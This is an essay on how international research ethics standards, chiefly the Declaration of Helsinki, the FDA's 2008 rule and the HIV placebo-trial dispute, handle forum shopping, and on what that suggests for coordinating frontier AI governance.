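# International Research Ethics Standards as a Precedent for Coordinating Frontier AI

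## Forum shopping and common research standards

International research ethics standards set out how doctors, companies and public agencies may carry out research on human beings. The best known is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted in 1964. The Health Research Authority's *World Medical Association announces adoption of the 2024 Revision* (2024), a notice from the British body that oversees such research, ranks it as the most important document in the history of research ethics. No government signs the Declaration and no court exists to enforce it. Other bodies have since written standards on drug trials, research in poor countries and human gene editing, partly out of concern that a study refused by one country would take place in another.

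Can voluntary standards keep risky research from moving to the most permissive country, and could the same method work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few developers who build them? The starting conditions are similar. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks of such models remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. Models from one country also reach users in many others, so a country may be harmed by work it had no say over.

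### What counts as forum shopping

In research, forum shopping means choosing where to do a study because the rules or the review there are weaker. The term comes from law, where it means picking the court most likely to rule in one's favour. Forum shopping can happen within one country. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, used the term for the choice among the committees that review studies, some of which are businesses whose clients are the sponsors of the studies they review. A sponsor is the company, institute or agency that starts, manages or pays for a study. When companies choose their location in this way, it is usually called regulatory arbitrage, which Bengio and colleagues define, for AI, as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules.

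The related term "ethics dumping" partly overlaps with forum shopping. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* traces it to the European Union's research programme in 2013. The European Commission used it to describe European organisations doing research outside the EU in ways Europe would not accept. Doris Schroeder, who led the drafting of a code against the practice, explained in The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation* that dumping depends on a gap between a rich setting with strong law and compliance and a poorer one without them. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* applies the same idea to AI.

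Ethics dumping and forum shopping differ in two ways. Researchers can engage in ethics dumping unintentionally, because they don't know the country they are working in or have never thought about the ethics of working there, whereas forum shopping requires a motive. Forum shoppers also need not choose a poor country, so a definition based on poverty would exclude destinations such as Hong Kong. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* reports that clinical trials moved towards countries with weaker privacy protection, and to Hong Kong among others, after those laws came in. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the laws caused the move.

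Much research goes abroad for reasons unrelated to lax rules. A malaria trial has to go where people have malaria. A trial for a rare disease may have to recruit in a dozen countries to find enough patients. Hospitals in some countries charge less and enrol volunteers faster, and some governments want a drug tested on their own population before they will allow its sale. Glickman, a researcher quoted by Duke Health, says that overseas trials generally raise local prosperity, education and access to care, and that new drugs need testing in diverse populations. He wants the trials to continue under a stronger framework for protecting participants.

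According to UConn Today's *The FDA's Lax Oversight of Research in Developing Countries Can Do Harm* (2021), participants in trials reviewed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came almost entirely from the United States until the early 2000s. A 2010 US government report then found that 78% of participants had enrolled overseas. That figure is hard to use as a measure of forum shopping because it is old and doesn't separate sponsors' reasons for going abroad. The article cites faster recruitment and lower expenses as well as loopholes in the FDA's oversight. To identify forum shopping, one would need to know whether each sponsor would have chosen the same place if the rules there had been as strict as at home. Outsiders can seldom find that out, since few sponsors write down that they left to escape a review.

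### When a sponsor moves

A small decision rule helps to keep the pieces apart. It is the author's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let S be what a sponsor saves through lighter rules abroad, C the cost of moving, p the chance that some authority refuses the results or punishes the sponsor, and L the loss if that happens. The sponsor moves when

S > C + p × L

Suppose S = 10, C = 3 and L = 40, in millions of dollars. If p is 0.1, C + pL is 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than 10, and the sponsor moves. If p is 0.3, C + pL is 3 + 12 = 15, and the sponsor stays. The tipping point is p = (10 − 3) / 40 = 0.175. So when the loss is large, a regulator can deter sponsors from moving by catching only a minority of evaders, in this example a little more than one in six.

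There are two obvious ways to change the sponsor's decision. One is harmonization, which means making several countries' rules the same, or close enough that one set of work satisfies them all. This lowers S. If p stays at 0.1 and the rules abroad move close enough to those at home that S drops from 10 to 6, the sponsor stays because 6 is less than 7, and no one has to inspect more often. But S depends on how officials apply the rules, so it barely changes if a country copies a strict text into its law but doesn't enforce it.

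The other way is to raise p, through better detection or through a condition on which results an authority will accept. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) sets such a condition for foreign studies that a sponsor ran without first applying to the FDA to test the drug. The agency counts such a study in support of a drug only if the sponsor followed good clinical practice (GCP), the standard for designing, running, recording and reporting clinical trials, and only if the agency can check the data by onsite inspection if necessary. It still looks at data from a study that fails these conditions, because the data may bear on the drug's safety, but the study doesn't help the sponsor win approval. The FDA claims no power over foreign clinics here, but it controls entry to the American market, so a sponsor loses a great deal if it spends years on a trial it cannot use.

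The effect of such a condition depends on whether anyone checks compliance. The UConn Today article, in which a researcher summarises a study of the FDA's procedures, argues that the agency oversees foreign trials less stringently than domestic ones. If that is right, foreign trials are checked much less than the regulation suggests.

The rule assumes that sponsors calculate, so it explains little about researchers who break standards out of ignorance, for whom training may do more than a higher p. It also doesn't help regulators deter a person with nothing to lose, such as a scientist who never intends to ask for marketing approval. S excludes ordinary savings, so they have to be counted in C. If hospitals abroad are cheap enough, C becomes negative and the sponsor goes even if the rules are identical. This complicates measuring success, because common standards make foreign results usable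 at home and so give honest sponsors more reason to work abroad. The number of trials overseas can therefore rise while forum shopping falls.

### How voluntary texts gain force

Two protections recur in nearly all the standards. One is the research ethics committee, an independent panel that must approve a study on people before it starts; Americans call it an institutional review board. A committee reviewing a trial of a new painkiller might, for example, demand a lower starting dose or reject the trial. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 1975 revision introduced such committees to the Declaration, eleven years after the first version.

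The other protection is informed consent, a person's free agreement to take part after learning what the study involves and what could go wrong. The FDA rule requires a sponsor with a foreign study to describe how it obtained consent and what incentives it offered participants. A payment that seems small in Maryland may equal several months' wages elsewhere, which may make the agreement less free.

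The Declaration is soft law, a written norm that binds nobody by itself. Another example is the code in TRUST (2018), which Schroeder and a large group of researchers and community representatives drafted to prevent ethics dumping. The European Commission adopted the code in August 2018, the first research funder to do so, and the publisher Nature Portfolio took it up in 2022 as a framework for research collaborations. Scientists who want the Commission's money therefore have a practical reason to comply. Voluntary standards usually gain force this way, when somebody who controls money, publication or a market requires compliance.

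Legislators and regulators can adopt an outside text more formally through incorporation by reference, which gives the text legal force by naming it, often in one fixed version, in a law or regulation. Before 2008, the FDA's regulation on foreign studies required sponsors to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or the law of the host country, where participants enrolled, if that law protected them better. The World Medical Association kept revising the Declaration, but the regulation still cited the 1989 version. In its 2008 rule, the FDA replaced the reference to the Declaration with its own definition of good clinical practice (GCP). It explained that the old version might confuse sponsors, that a new rulemaking after each revision would be burdensome, and that it could not adopt changes that conflicted with American law. Any authority that borrows an outside text must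 either cite a fixed version, which becomes outdated, or commit to following every future version, which gives part of its lawmaking power to people it does not control.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings medicines regulators and drug companies together to write common technical guidelines. According to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, member regulators adopt these guidelines and are expected to implement them. For example, the FDA adopted the ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, known as E6, as guidance for industry in 1997.

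Common rules also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination on AI constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe governments and companies as caught between arbitrage, where firms exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where each country closes itself off behind its own regime. They think this may lead to a push to harmonize rules within clubs of countries that share interests, against pressure towards isolation.

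Mutual acceptance concerns results, and it can go further than harmonization. An authority accepts data, tests or reviews from another country because both have agreed on the standard behind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has run such a system for chemicals since 1981. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, participating countries must accept safety data from a laboratory in any other participating country if it follows the agreed test methods and laboratory practices. The incentive is clear, since a full set of tests on one new pesticide ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million. In *Testing of chemicals*, the OECD estimates that its own programme saves about €309 million a year across 38 members and seven other countries.

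Two features of the chemicals system matter for forum shopping. The 1981 decision, unlike the Declaration, binds the countries that take part, and every ten years inspectors from other countries visit each national programme that monitors laboratories. Without some check like these visits, mutual acceptance could make forum shopping easier, because results accepted by one lenient authority would also be accepted in every other participating country.

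### Who writes the standards, and for whom

The modern texts on research ethics begin with the Nuremberg Code, part of a 1947 judgment in which American judges convicted Nazi doctors of murderous experiments on prisoners. The Code lists ten conditions for permissible research, starting with voluntary consent. It was meant for anyone who experiments on human beings, but no organisation was set up to revise or oversee it.

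The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Doctors wrote it, and for most of its history it was addressed to doctors, but the 2024 revision addresses everyone involved in medical research. The declaration's primary purpose has always been to protect study participants, wherever the research takes place.

In 1982 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO founded in 1949, published guidelines on applying the Declaration's principles, especially in developing countries. CIOMS wrote them with WHO for the sponsors, ethics committees and health authorities who decide whether a foreign-funded study should go ahead. A central concern was that outside sponsors would exploit poor populations, so the guidelines come closer to addressing forum shopping than the Declaration does, though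 they also cover many other subjects.

ICH, founded in 1990, had a more commercial starting point. The Graduate Institute (2019) lists six founding parties: the drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States, and the pharmaceutical industry's association from each of the three. They write for companies that want to sell a medicine and for the officials who decide whether to allow it. ICH (2021) describes its purpose as promoting public health and lists the prevention of unnecessary duplicate trials first. A company that must run separate trials for the United States, the European Union and Japan wastes money and exposes more people than necessary to an untested drug. Preventing forum shopping was at most a side benefit of the resulting common trial standards.

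WHO, which had helped write the CIOMS guidelines, took up genome editing much later, and in a hurry. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. This was heritable genome editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The following month, WHO set up an expert committee to advise governments and research institutions on how to oversee human genome editing, including treatments that change only the patient. Part of the problem, explicitly, was that such work might move to permissive countries. This is hard to address with the decision rule above, because a clinic that sells embryo editing directly to prospective parents does not need to submit its data to the FDA, so a refusal by the FDA would not affect it.

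## The Declaration of Helsinki

Delegates from the private associations that make up the World Medical Association passed the Declaration of Helsinki at a conference. The Association cannot license a doctor or stop a trial, but European drug law cites the Declaration, and an ethics committee in Bangkok certifies that studies comply with it.

### Who votes, and how a revision passes

The World Medical Association's *Articles and Bylaws* (2023) limits full membership to national doctors' associations, normally one per country, and excludes any that a government controls. Their delegates must be licensed doctors. Patients, regulators, drug companies and ethics committees have no vote. Each association has one vote for every 10,000 members, or part of 10,000, for whom it has paid dues, so one that pays for 24,900 doctors has three votes. Large, rich associations therefore have the most votes,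 and an association that cannot afford dues for all its doctors may have fewer than its size would allow.

Most decisions need a simple majority, but a text on medical ethics needs the support of three-quarters of the delegates who vote, so a little over a quarter of them can block a revision. The quorum is a fifth of the members holding a fifth of the votes. In theory, delegates with 15% of all votes (three-quarters of 20%) could revise the Declaration.

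The steps before the vote make that unlikely. Under the World Medical Association's *Procedures and Operating Policies* (2024), a national association or a standing committee can propose a change. The Medical Ethics Committee can then send the proposal to every national association for comment, and a workgroup collates the replies and writes a new draft. If the committee accepts the draft, amended or not, the draft goes to the Council, the governing board, which can amend it again or send it back. The General Assembly normally votes only on what the Council has approved. The World Medical Association must also review each of its declarations at least every ten years.

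For the latest revision, the Council set up a workgroup in April 2022 under Jack Resneck, a former president of the American Medical Association. *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (Resneck, 2024) describes a group with members from 19 countries and invited bioethicists. The group held meetings around the world on subjects including research during pandemics (Tokyo), research in poor settings (the Vatican) and what participants should receive after a trial (Johannesburg). It also took public comments twice, in the winter and summer before the vote. The General Assembly adopted the text in Helsinki on 19 October 2024. In the World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024), the association's president called the 30-month revision a "mammoth" process.

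The consultation changed the text. The drafters considered adding "social value" to the purposes of research but dropped the phrase after commenters objected that it was vague and that different cultures would read it differently. They also dropped a proposal to allow placebos more widely after long discussions in Latin America. People outside the medical profession could therefore influence the wording, although only doctors could vote on it.

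### What the revisions added

The first version drew on the Nuremberg Code and, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, even more on principles the association had issued in 1954. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* identifies that version's two central demands as obtaining consent before research began and putting the participant's welfare ahead of the researcher's scientific ambitions. Researchers were largely left to judge for themselves whether they had met these demands.

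The 1975 revision introduced review by an independent committee, and it may also have been the first document on research ethics to use the term "informed consent". Researchers had to send their protocol, the written plan of the study, to the committee for "consideration, comment and guidance". On a literal reading, a researcher in 1980 could listen to the committee's objections and then go ahead. The 2000 revision added a requirement for the committee's approval "where appropriate", and the 2008 revision removed that qualification.

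Later revisions covered more subjects. The term "vulnerability" first appeared in 2000, according to *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*. A duty to register clinical trials followed in 2008. *The revised Declaration of Helsinki* (2016) lists four substantial changes made in 2013, covering compensation for injured participants, placebos, vulnerable groups and what happens after a trial ends.

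A revision can also weaken protections. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Declaration of Helsinki revisions weaken patient protections, researchers say* (2014) reports an analysis by three researchers, including the director of Zimbabwe's medical research council. The 2008 text had entitled participants to share in the benefits of a study, and the researchers thought the 2013 wording was a step in the wrong direction. This matters to people in a poor host country because a successful trial may produce a drug they could never afford.

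### The clauses that bear on forum shopping

Under paragraph 10 of the 2024 text, researchers must consider the rules of the country where the research originated and of the country where it takes place, but no national or international requirement should reduce or eliminate the Declaration's protections. If a country's law lets a hospital test a drug without any committee's approval, a doctor who takes a study there to save time breaks no law but still breaches the Declaration. The paragraph doesn't change that country's law, but it gives the doctor's colleagues, funder and publisher a ground for objecting.

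Paragraph 23 contains the newest barrier, a requirement that ethics committees in both the sponsoring country and the host country approve the protocol for international collaborative research. The 2013 version required approval by "the concerned research ethics committee" without specifying a country. If everyone followed the new rule, a sponsor could no longer escape review at home by moving a trial abroad, and S, the saving in the decision rule above, would shrink.

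Companies have several ways around the paragraph. The Declaration does not define collaborative research, so a company that pays a contractor to run its trial abroad might argue that it is not collaborating with anyone. When a company has subsidiaries in thirty countries, it is also not obvious which one is the sponsoring country. Any committee in the right country will do, so companies can still choose among the competing committees that Lemmens and Elliott described. The paragraph also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between two committees.

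Two approvals give little protection if the committees are weak, and most of the other changes to paragraph 23 address that. The 2013 text required a committee to be transparent, qualified and independent of the researcher and the sponsor. The 2024 text requires it to have enough independence and authority to resist undue influence, and enough resources to do its work. Its members and staff must have adequate training and diversity, and at least one member must come from the general public. The committee must also know local circumstances. A committee in Boston can check the statistics of a trial in rural Uganda, but it may not know whether a participant there can refuse a local doctor's request, or what a payment of twenty dollars means to a family. Finally, the committee must be able to withdraw its approval and suspend research already under way. The Declaration has no plan to fund any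 of this, and committees in poor countries may need the money most.

A sponsor that follows the Declaration's rules on registration and publication can still move a trial to a lenient country, but it cannot hide the trial or its results. Paragraph 35 requires researchers to register a study in a public database before they recruit the first participant. Under paragraph 36, they must make the results public, including negative and inconclusive ones, and journals should not accept reports of research that breached the Declaration.

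All these clauses depend on the right people feeling bound by them. The 2013 text was addressed primarily to physicians and encouraged others to adopt its principles. But a sponsor's managers, not doctors in the host country, usually decide where a trial takes place. Under the 2024 text, all individuals, teams and organisations in medical research should uphold the principles, and many paragraphs now cover "physicians and other researchers". Resneck acknowledges that some people question the association's authority over anyone who isn't a doctor. He answers that a doctor's duty to protect participants holds no matter who performs the research. That is a decent moral argument, but it gives the association no new way to make a company comply.

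### How the text gains legal force

The most direct route is citation in law, and the version cited matters. The US regulation that the FDA dropped in 2008 named the 1989 text. In the European Union, Article 3 of Directive 2005/28/EC, on good clinical practice, named the 1996 text, although the association had adopted a newer one in 2000. The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, names the 2008 text. Legislators passed it in April 2014, six months after the association replaced that version. The reference is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law's purpose. Recitals help judges interpret the articles but create no duties.

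None of those three versions requires committees in both countries to approve the research. The delegates in Helsinki could add that requirement to the Declaration, but not to laws that cite an older version.

Regulators also use the Declaration where no statute names it. For *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, Skierka and Michels (2018) sent a questionnaire to drug regulators in 93 countries between 2012 and 2014, and 32 completed it. Thirty answered that the Declaration was relevant. Twenty-two said they followed the latest version, which for this survey meant the 2008 text. The Czech and German authorities named the 1996 version, Namibia and Zimbabwe the 2000 version, and Uganda the 2002 version, while Tanzania selected four versions. Health Canada replied that it had not adopted the Declaration.

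These answers probably make the Declaration look stronger than it is. Two-thirds of the regulators did not complete the questionnaire, and the rest were describing their own conduct. An official can also find a text "relevant" and still approve a trial that departs from it. Still, the list includes regulators from Argentina, Botswana, Japan and Saudi Arabia, and very few voluntary texts have such wide reach.

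Some of the Declaration's force is indirect. The American regulator told Skierka and Michels that it uses ICH guidelines in its work, and that these refer to the Declaration's principles without naming a version. A company that follows the ICH's guideline on good clinical practice therefore follows some of the Declaration, even in a country whose law does not mention it.

Ethics committees provide another route, because where the law forbids a study without a committee's approval, researchers must in practice meet the standard that the committee chooses. For example, the committee at Mahidol University's Faculty of Tropical Medicine certified that the protocol for *Conducting human challenge studies in LMICs*, a survey of researchers in Thailand, complied with the Declaration and with the ICH's guidelines. Committees can also keep up with revisions more easily than parliaments. The Norwegian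 National Research Ethics Committees' *Declaration of Helsinki*, a page on their website, links to the association's current text.

Funders can require compliance with the Declaration as a condition of their grants, but journals mostly rely on a sentence in the manuscript. *Ethical requirements for musculoskeletal research involving human subjects* explains that authors who declare that their study "conforms to the Declaration of Helsinki" take responsibility for guaranteeing that participants consented and that the study was registered and had outside review. An editor in London has little means of checking what happened in a clinic on another continent, so the journal depends largely on the author's word.

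The World Medical Association plays almost no part in disciplining doctors who breach the Declaration. Its bylaws provide for discipline only against member associations, and only after another member complains. The section on members' obligations requires them to promote the association's work, answer its questionnaires and report developments in their own countries, but not to enforce the Declaration. Discipline therefore depends on the national bodies that license doctors or write their codes of conduct. A body that makes the Declaration part of its code can punish a doctor for a breach even if the trial was legal in the country that hosted it. This is useful against forum shopping by doctors, but it does not reach a company's managers, who hold no medical licence.

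### Do researchers know it and follow it?

In two African surveys, most of the young doctors and students knew little or nothing of the Declaration. *Biomedical research ethics in Cameroon* covers medical students and hospital trainees. Of the 182 who answered the question on the Declaration, 57% did not know it existed and 13% knew what was in it. In *Trainee resident participation in health research in a resource-constrained setting*, a survey of 136 trainee doctors in Nigeria, 57% had little awareness of the Declaration and 7% had satisfactory awareness. Of the 63 Nigerian trainees who did research, 31 had at least a fair knowledge of the Declaration, compared with 28 of the 73 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

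At a hospital in Riyadh, however, researchers were much more likely than physicians or nurses to know about the Declaration. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital* reports that 23% of researchers (11 out of 48) were unaware of it, compared with 53% of physicians and 76% of nurses.

These are small local samples, and students and trainees do not run international trials. The figures also don't measure misconduct. A doctor who has never read the Declaration may still follow it because the hospital's committee requires consent forms and registration. But the low figures from Cameroon and Nigeria suggest that, in some host countries, compliance depends almost entirely on that committee. If it misses a problem in a foreign sponsor's protocol, the young doctors who recruit the patients may not know that there is a standard they can appeal to.

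Trial registration is a better test of conduct, because outsiders can compare the date of registration with the date when the first participant enrolled. Since July 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, has made registration by that date a condition of publication. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* followed trials that the journal had rejected for missing the deadline. Many later appeared in other high-impact journals that claimed to follow the same rule but either did not check the dates or did not object to them, and the published papers often did not mention the late registration. The study measured compliance with the editors' rule rather than with the Declaration, but the Declaration has contained practically the same requirement since 2008. Rejected authors routinely submit elsewhere,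 so this need not have been deliberate forum shopping, but it undermined the rule in the same way.

### Too vague, too often revised, unenforced

Good evidence supports the complaint that the Declaration is vague. When Skierka and Michels asked regulators what "serious harm" meant in its paragraph on placebos, fourteen mentioned lasting disability, but only six mentioned a stay in hospital. A sponsor could compare such readings and choose the most convenient. EASE's *Reconsidering the Declaration of Helsinki* (2013) summarises an article published in The Lancet that year, in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wanted the next revision to establish universal minimum standards without which research is unethical. His request suggests that the Declaration had not plainly done so already.

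Critics also complain that the text changes too often. Goodyear, Krleza-Jeric and Lemmens (2007), in *The Declaration of Helsinki*, counted five revisions and two clarifications, and the association has revised the text three more times since. After each revision, researchers who want to comply have to ask which version is meant. But revising less often would also have a drawback, since the original 1964 text did not provide for independent committees.

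Defenders reply that the Declaration spread because it was short and belonged to the medical profession. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Revising the Declaration of Helsinki* (2013), which reprints part of an editorial from the medical journal BMJ, describes being "essentially written by doctors for doctors" as key to the Declaration's adoption. Resneck's workgroup knew that some people wanted more detail but deliberately kept the text short. Skierka and Michels add that general wording lets local regulators adapt the principles to their circumstances.

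The argument from brevity is plausible. No parliament had to ratify the Declaration, and a lawmaker or editor can adopt a few pages of principles in one sentence. A detailed code would be much harder to adopt because it would give people more provisions to dispute. The argument from ownership is weaker than it looks. Doctors wrote the Declaration, but in several of the surveys above, most of the doctors or trainees barely knew it. It was mainly regulators, committees and editors who gave it force, and they might have accepted a good short text from another respected body.

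Neither argument answers the complaint about enforcement. In *Helsinki doctrine under review* (2012), a news report in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, a critic named Carome observes that drug companies look to the laws of the countries where they will seek approval and have been moving research to places with looser standards. Ramin Parsa-Parsi, who chaired the Declaration's previous revision, replies that it has value as an umbrella for the other guidelines. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Carome's point. A company that does only what the law requires will follow the Declaration when a country whose market it needs makes this a condition of approval, and the United States no longer does.

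## The placebo dispute and the US break with the Declaration

The United States dropped the Declaration from its rules on foreign drug studies in 2008, after a long dispute over placebos that grew heated with HIV trials in Africa and Thailand. A placebo is a dummy treatment that researchers give to a control group for comparison. Under the Declaration's 1989 text, every patient in a study, including the control group, should get the "best proven" treatment. The dispute was over whether that meant the best anywhere in the world or the best available where the trial took place.

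### The zidovudine trials

A woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child during pregnancy or birth. The ACTG 076 trial tested whether the drug zidovudine (AZT) would prevent this. Women took it five times a day during pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. According to *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994), 13 of 180 babies in the zidovudine group had HIV, compared with 40 of 183 in the placebo group. Adjusted for babies who had not yet been followed for the full period, the estimated rates at 18 months were 8.3% and 25.5%. The placebo group was defensible because nobody had yet shown that any drug prevented transmission.

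The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recounts that a government task force issued recommendations in August 1994 for using zidovudine to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV. But the full regimen cost about $800 per patient, according to Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*, and many women in poor countries first saw a doctor too late in pregnancy to follow it. *Ethics in international health research* reports that a WHO panel judged the regimen too expensive for developing countries and recommended testing a simpler one against a placebo. It adds that researchers soon started 18 trials, 15 of them with placebo groups.

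The main funders were the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, a 1997 editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Angell quotes their directors as arguing that pregnant women at the trial sites were getting no drug against transmission anyway, and that a placebo group would show most quickly and reliably whether a short course worked better than no drug. *It is not just about “the trial”* gives another argument from the time, that researchers comparing a short course with the full regimen might reject the short course for falling short of a treatment the country could not afford, and that the trial would need more time and money.

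The arithmetic supports the point about size. Suppose that 25% of babies get HIV without treatment, 12% with a short course and 8% with the full one. (The 12% is invented.) A standard formula for the number of women needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two transmission rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the short course with a placebo takes about 136 women per group. Comparing it with the full course takes about 880. The larger trial would also leave a poor country's health ministry guessing how much better the short course was than nothing. Researchers couldn't safely borrow the untreated rate from ACTG 076, because rates varied a great deal. Msamanga and Fawzi, in an editorial printed beside Angell's, gave 30 to 45% for African studies and 7 to 30%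 for European and American ones.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked the trials in the same issue of the journal. In its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials* to the US health secretary, the group asked that every woman be offered some course of zidovudine or something similarly effective, though not necessarily the $800 regimen. It accepted trials that compared such treatments with each other. Its main charge was a double standard. Both American-funded studies in the United States gave all the women effective drugs, but only one of 16 studies in developing countries gave zidovudine to every group.

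Angell agreed with them and compared the funders' defence to the one offered for the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972. Defenders of that study had also argued that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway. The defences resemble each other more than the studies do, since the Tuskegee researchers deceived the men and withheld penicillin long after it had become widely available.

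The directors of the NIH and the CDC, Harold Varmus and David Satcher, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) that placebo designs gave definitive answers about safety and effectiveness in the place where the study was done. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports two other replies, that several American review boards had approved the work and that there was no point in testing treatments Africans couldn't afford. The reply about cost didn't address Lurie and Wolfe's proposal, which was that every woman should get a course that worked. The difficulty with their proposal was that nobody had yet shown that a cheap course worked. Public Citizen later cited unpublished ACTG 076 data as indicating that a shorter course might work as well as a longer one, but the remaining uncertainty was also a reason to run a trial.

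The first result came in February 1998, when a short course costing $50 was found to cut transmission by 40 to 50%, according to The New York Review of Books. A placebo trial had produced this useful result quickly, but the result also weakened the case for further placebo groups. By July, Public Citizen was complaining in *Health Group Attacks Second Generation* (1998) that researchers were designing new trials that still withheld the short course. Even the short course was expensive for sub-Saharan Africa, where Msamanga and Fawzi put average health spending at $11 per person per year.

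A trial without a placebo group was possible, at least in Thailand. *Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission of HIV Type 1* (Lallemant et al., 2000) compared a regimen like the one in ACTG 076 with shorter versions. According to Angell, the NIH had pressed Lallemant to include a placebo group.

This was only partly forum shopping. American boards approved the trials, so nobody went abroad to escape review, and paragraph 23 of the current Declaration, which requires approval from committees in both countries, would probably not have stopped them. But the boards accepted a placebo group abroad that they would hardly have accepted at home. Angell suspected that research in poor countries was becoming more attractive as rules at home grew stricter, and that may be true in general. In this case, researchers also had an innocent reason to go abroad, because the women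 who needed a cheaper regimen lived there.

### From "best proven" to two exceptions

The dispute soon reached the texts themselves. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials*, warned of attempts to weaken the Declaration and to rewrite the CIOMS guidelines. Skierka and Michels reprint the Declaration's successive wordings, which come down to this:

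| Version | When a control group may go without the best proven treatment |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Never |
| 1996 | When no proven treatment exists |
| 2000 | When no proven treatment exists |
| 2002 note | Also when there are compelling methodological reasons, or when the condition is minor and a placebo adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm |
| 2008 | When no proven treatment exists, or when there are compelling methodological reasons and no risk of serious or irreversible harm |
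| 2013 | As in 2008, but only additional risk counts, and a less effective treatment may replace the placebo |

The 2000 revision caused the outcry, even though its placebo exception was almost identical to the 1996 wording. The HIV trials had probably led people to read the exception as a rule that someone might enforce. The World Medical Association responded in 2002 with a "note of clarification" that changed the rule.

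Because the 2002 note joined its two justifications for a placebo with "or", a researcher with a good enough methodological reason could use one even if patients might suffer serious harm. The limit on harm applied only to minor conditions. The zidovudine trials might well have passed under that wording. The 2008 text replaced "or" with "and", so a methodological reason no longer suffices if the patient could die or suffer lasting damage, as a child infected with HIV plainly could.

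In 2024 the drafters dropped a proposal to allow placebos more widely and kept the two exceptions. The clause still doesn't specify whether "best proven" means best in the world or best available locally.

### How regulators interpret the clause

None of the 32 regulators in Skierka and Michels's survey always required a placebo group when effective treatment existed. Twenty wanted or accepted one in some cases, such as when the disease was not life-threatening or when patients would suffer only temporary discomfort. Nine, seven of them African, insisted on standard treatment for the control group. On paper, a company looking for a lenient placebo policy would have done better in Israel or the Netherlands than in Kenya, contrary to the usual picture of forum shopping.

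Some of the other answers make that less reassuring. The regulators of Israel, Senegal, Uganda and the United Kingdom thought the clause allowed placebos when an effective treatment exists but is not available where the trial takes place. The NIH made essentially the same argument in 1997. Botswana and Uganda also counted the high price of existing treatment as a methodological reason for using placebos. Yet Senegal and Uganda were among the nine that said they always required standard treatment. The questionnaire let officials tick several answers to one question, and Skierka and Michels concede that this made some replies impossible to interpret.

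Regulators in Germany, Ghana, the United States and the EU gave a more scientific reason: assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to tell a drug that works from one that doesn't. Suppose 40% of patients improve on a new antidepressant and 40% improve on an old one. Both drugs may have worked, or the same share of patients may have improved without either, and researchers can't tell which without a placebo group. For some diseases, they can avoid this problem with an add-on trial, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and half also get the new drug. But that design shows only what the new drug adds to the old one, so it is less useful for testing a drug meant to replace it.

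### The FDA writes its own standard

When the Declaration changed in 2000, the US regulation on foreign drug studies run without first filing an investigational new drug application still contained the full text of the 1989 version. In 2001 the FDA confirmed in guidance that the regulation referred to that version. On 10 June 2004 the agency proposed to drop the Declaration and require good clinical practice (GCP) instead. It received 32 comments and published the final rule on 28 April 2008, and the rule took effect on 27 October that year.

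Besides the difficulty of citing a text that others keep revising, the FDA gave two practical reasons for preferring the ICH guideline on good clinical practice (GCP) to the Declaration. The guideline sets out responsibilities in more detail, including those for monitoring the trial and reporting adverse events. The agency also wanted data it could trust, and the Declaration says that enrolling people in a badly designed trial is unethical but gives little guidance on running a good one.

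The disagreement over placebos was more openly political. The FDA believed that paragraph 29 of the 2000 text conflicted with American law, which requires the agency to judge drugs on "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and does not rule out a placebo just because another treatment exists. Paragraph 30 would have assured participants of the best proven treatment after a trial, which the agency considered a health policy matter outside its role. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008) also lists placebos among the reasons the FDA had not adopted the later versions.

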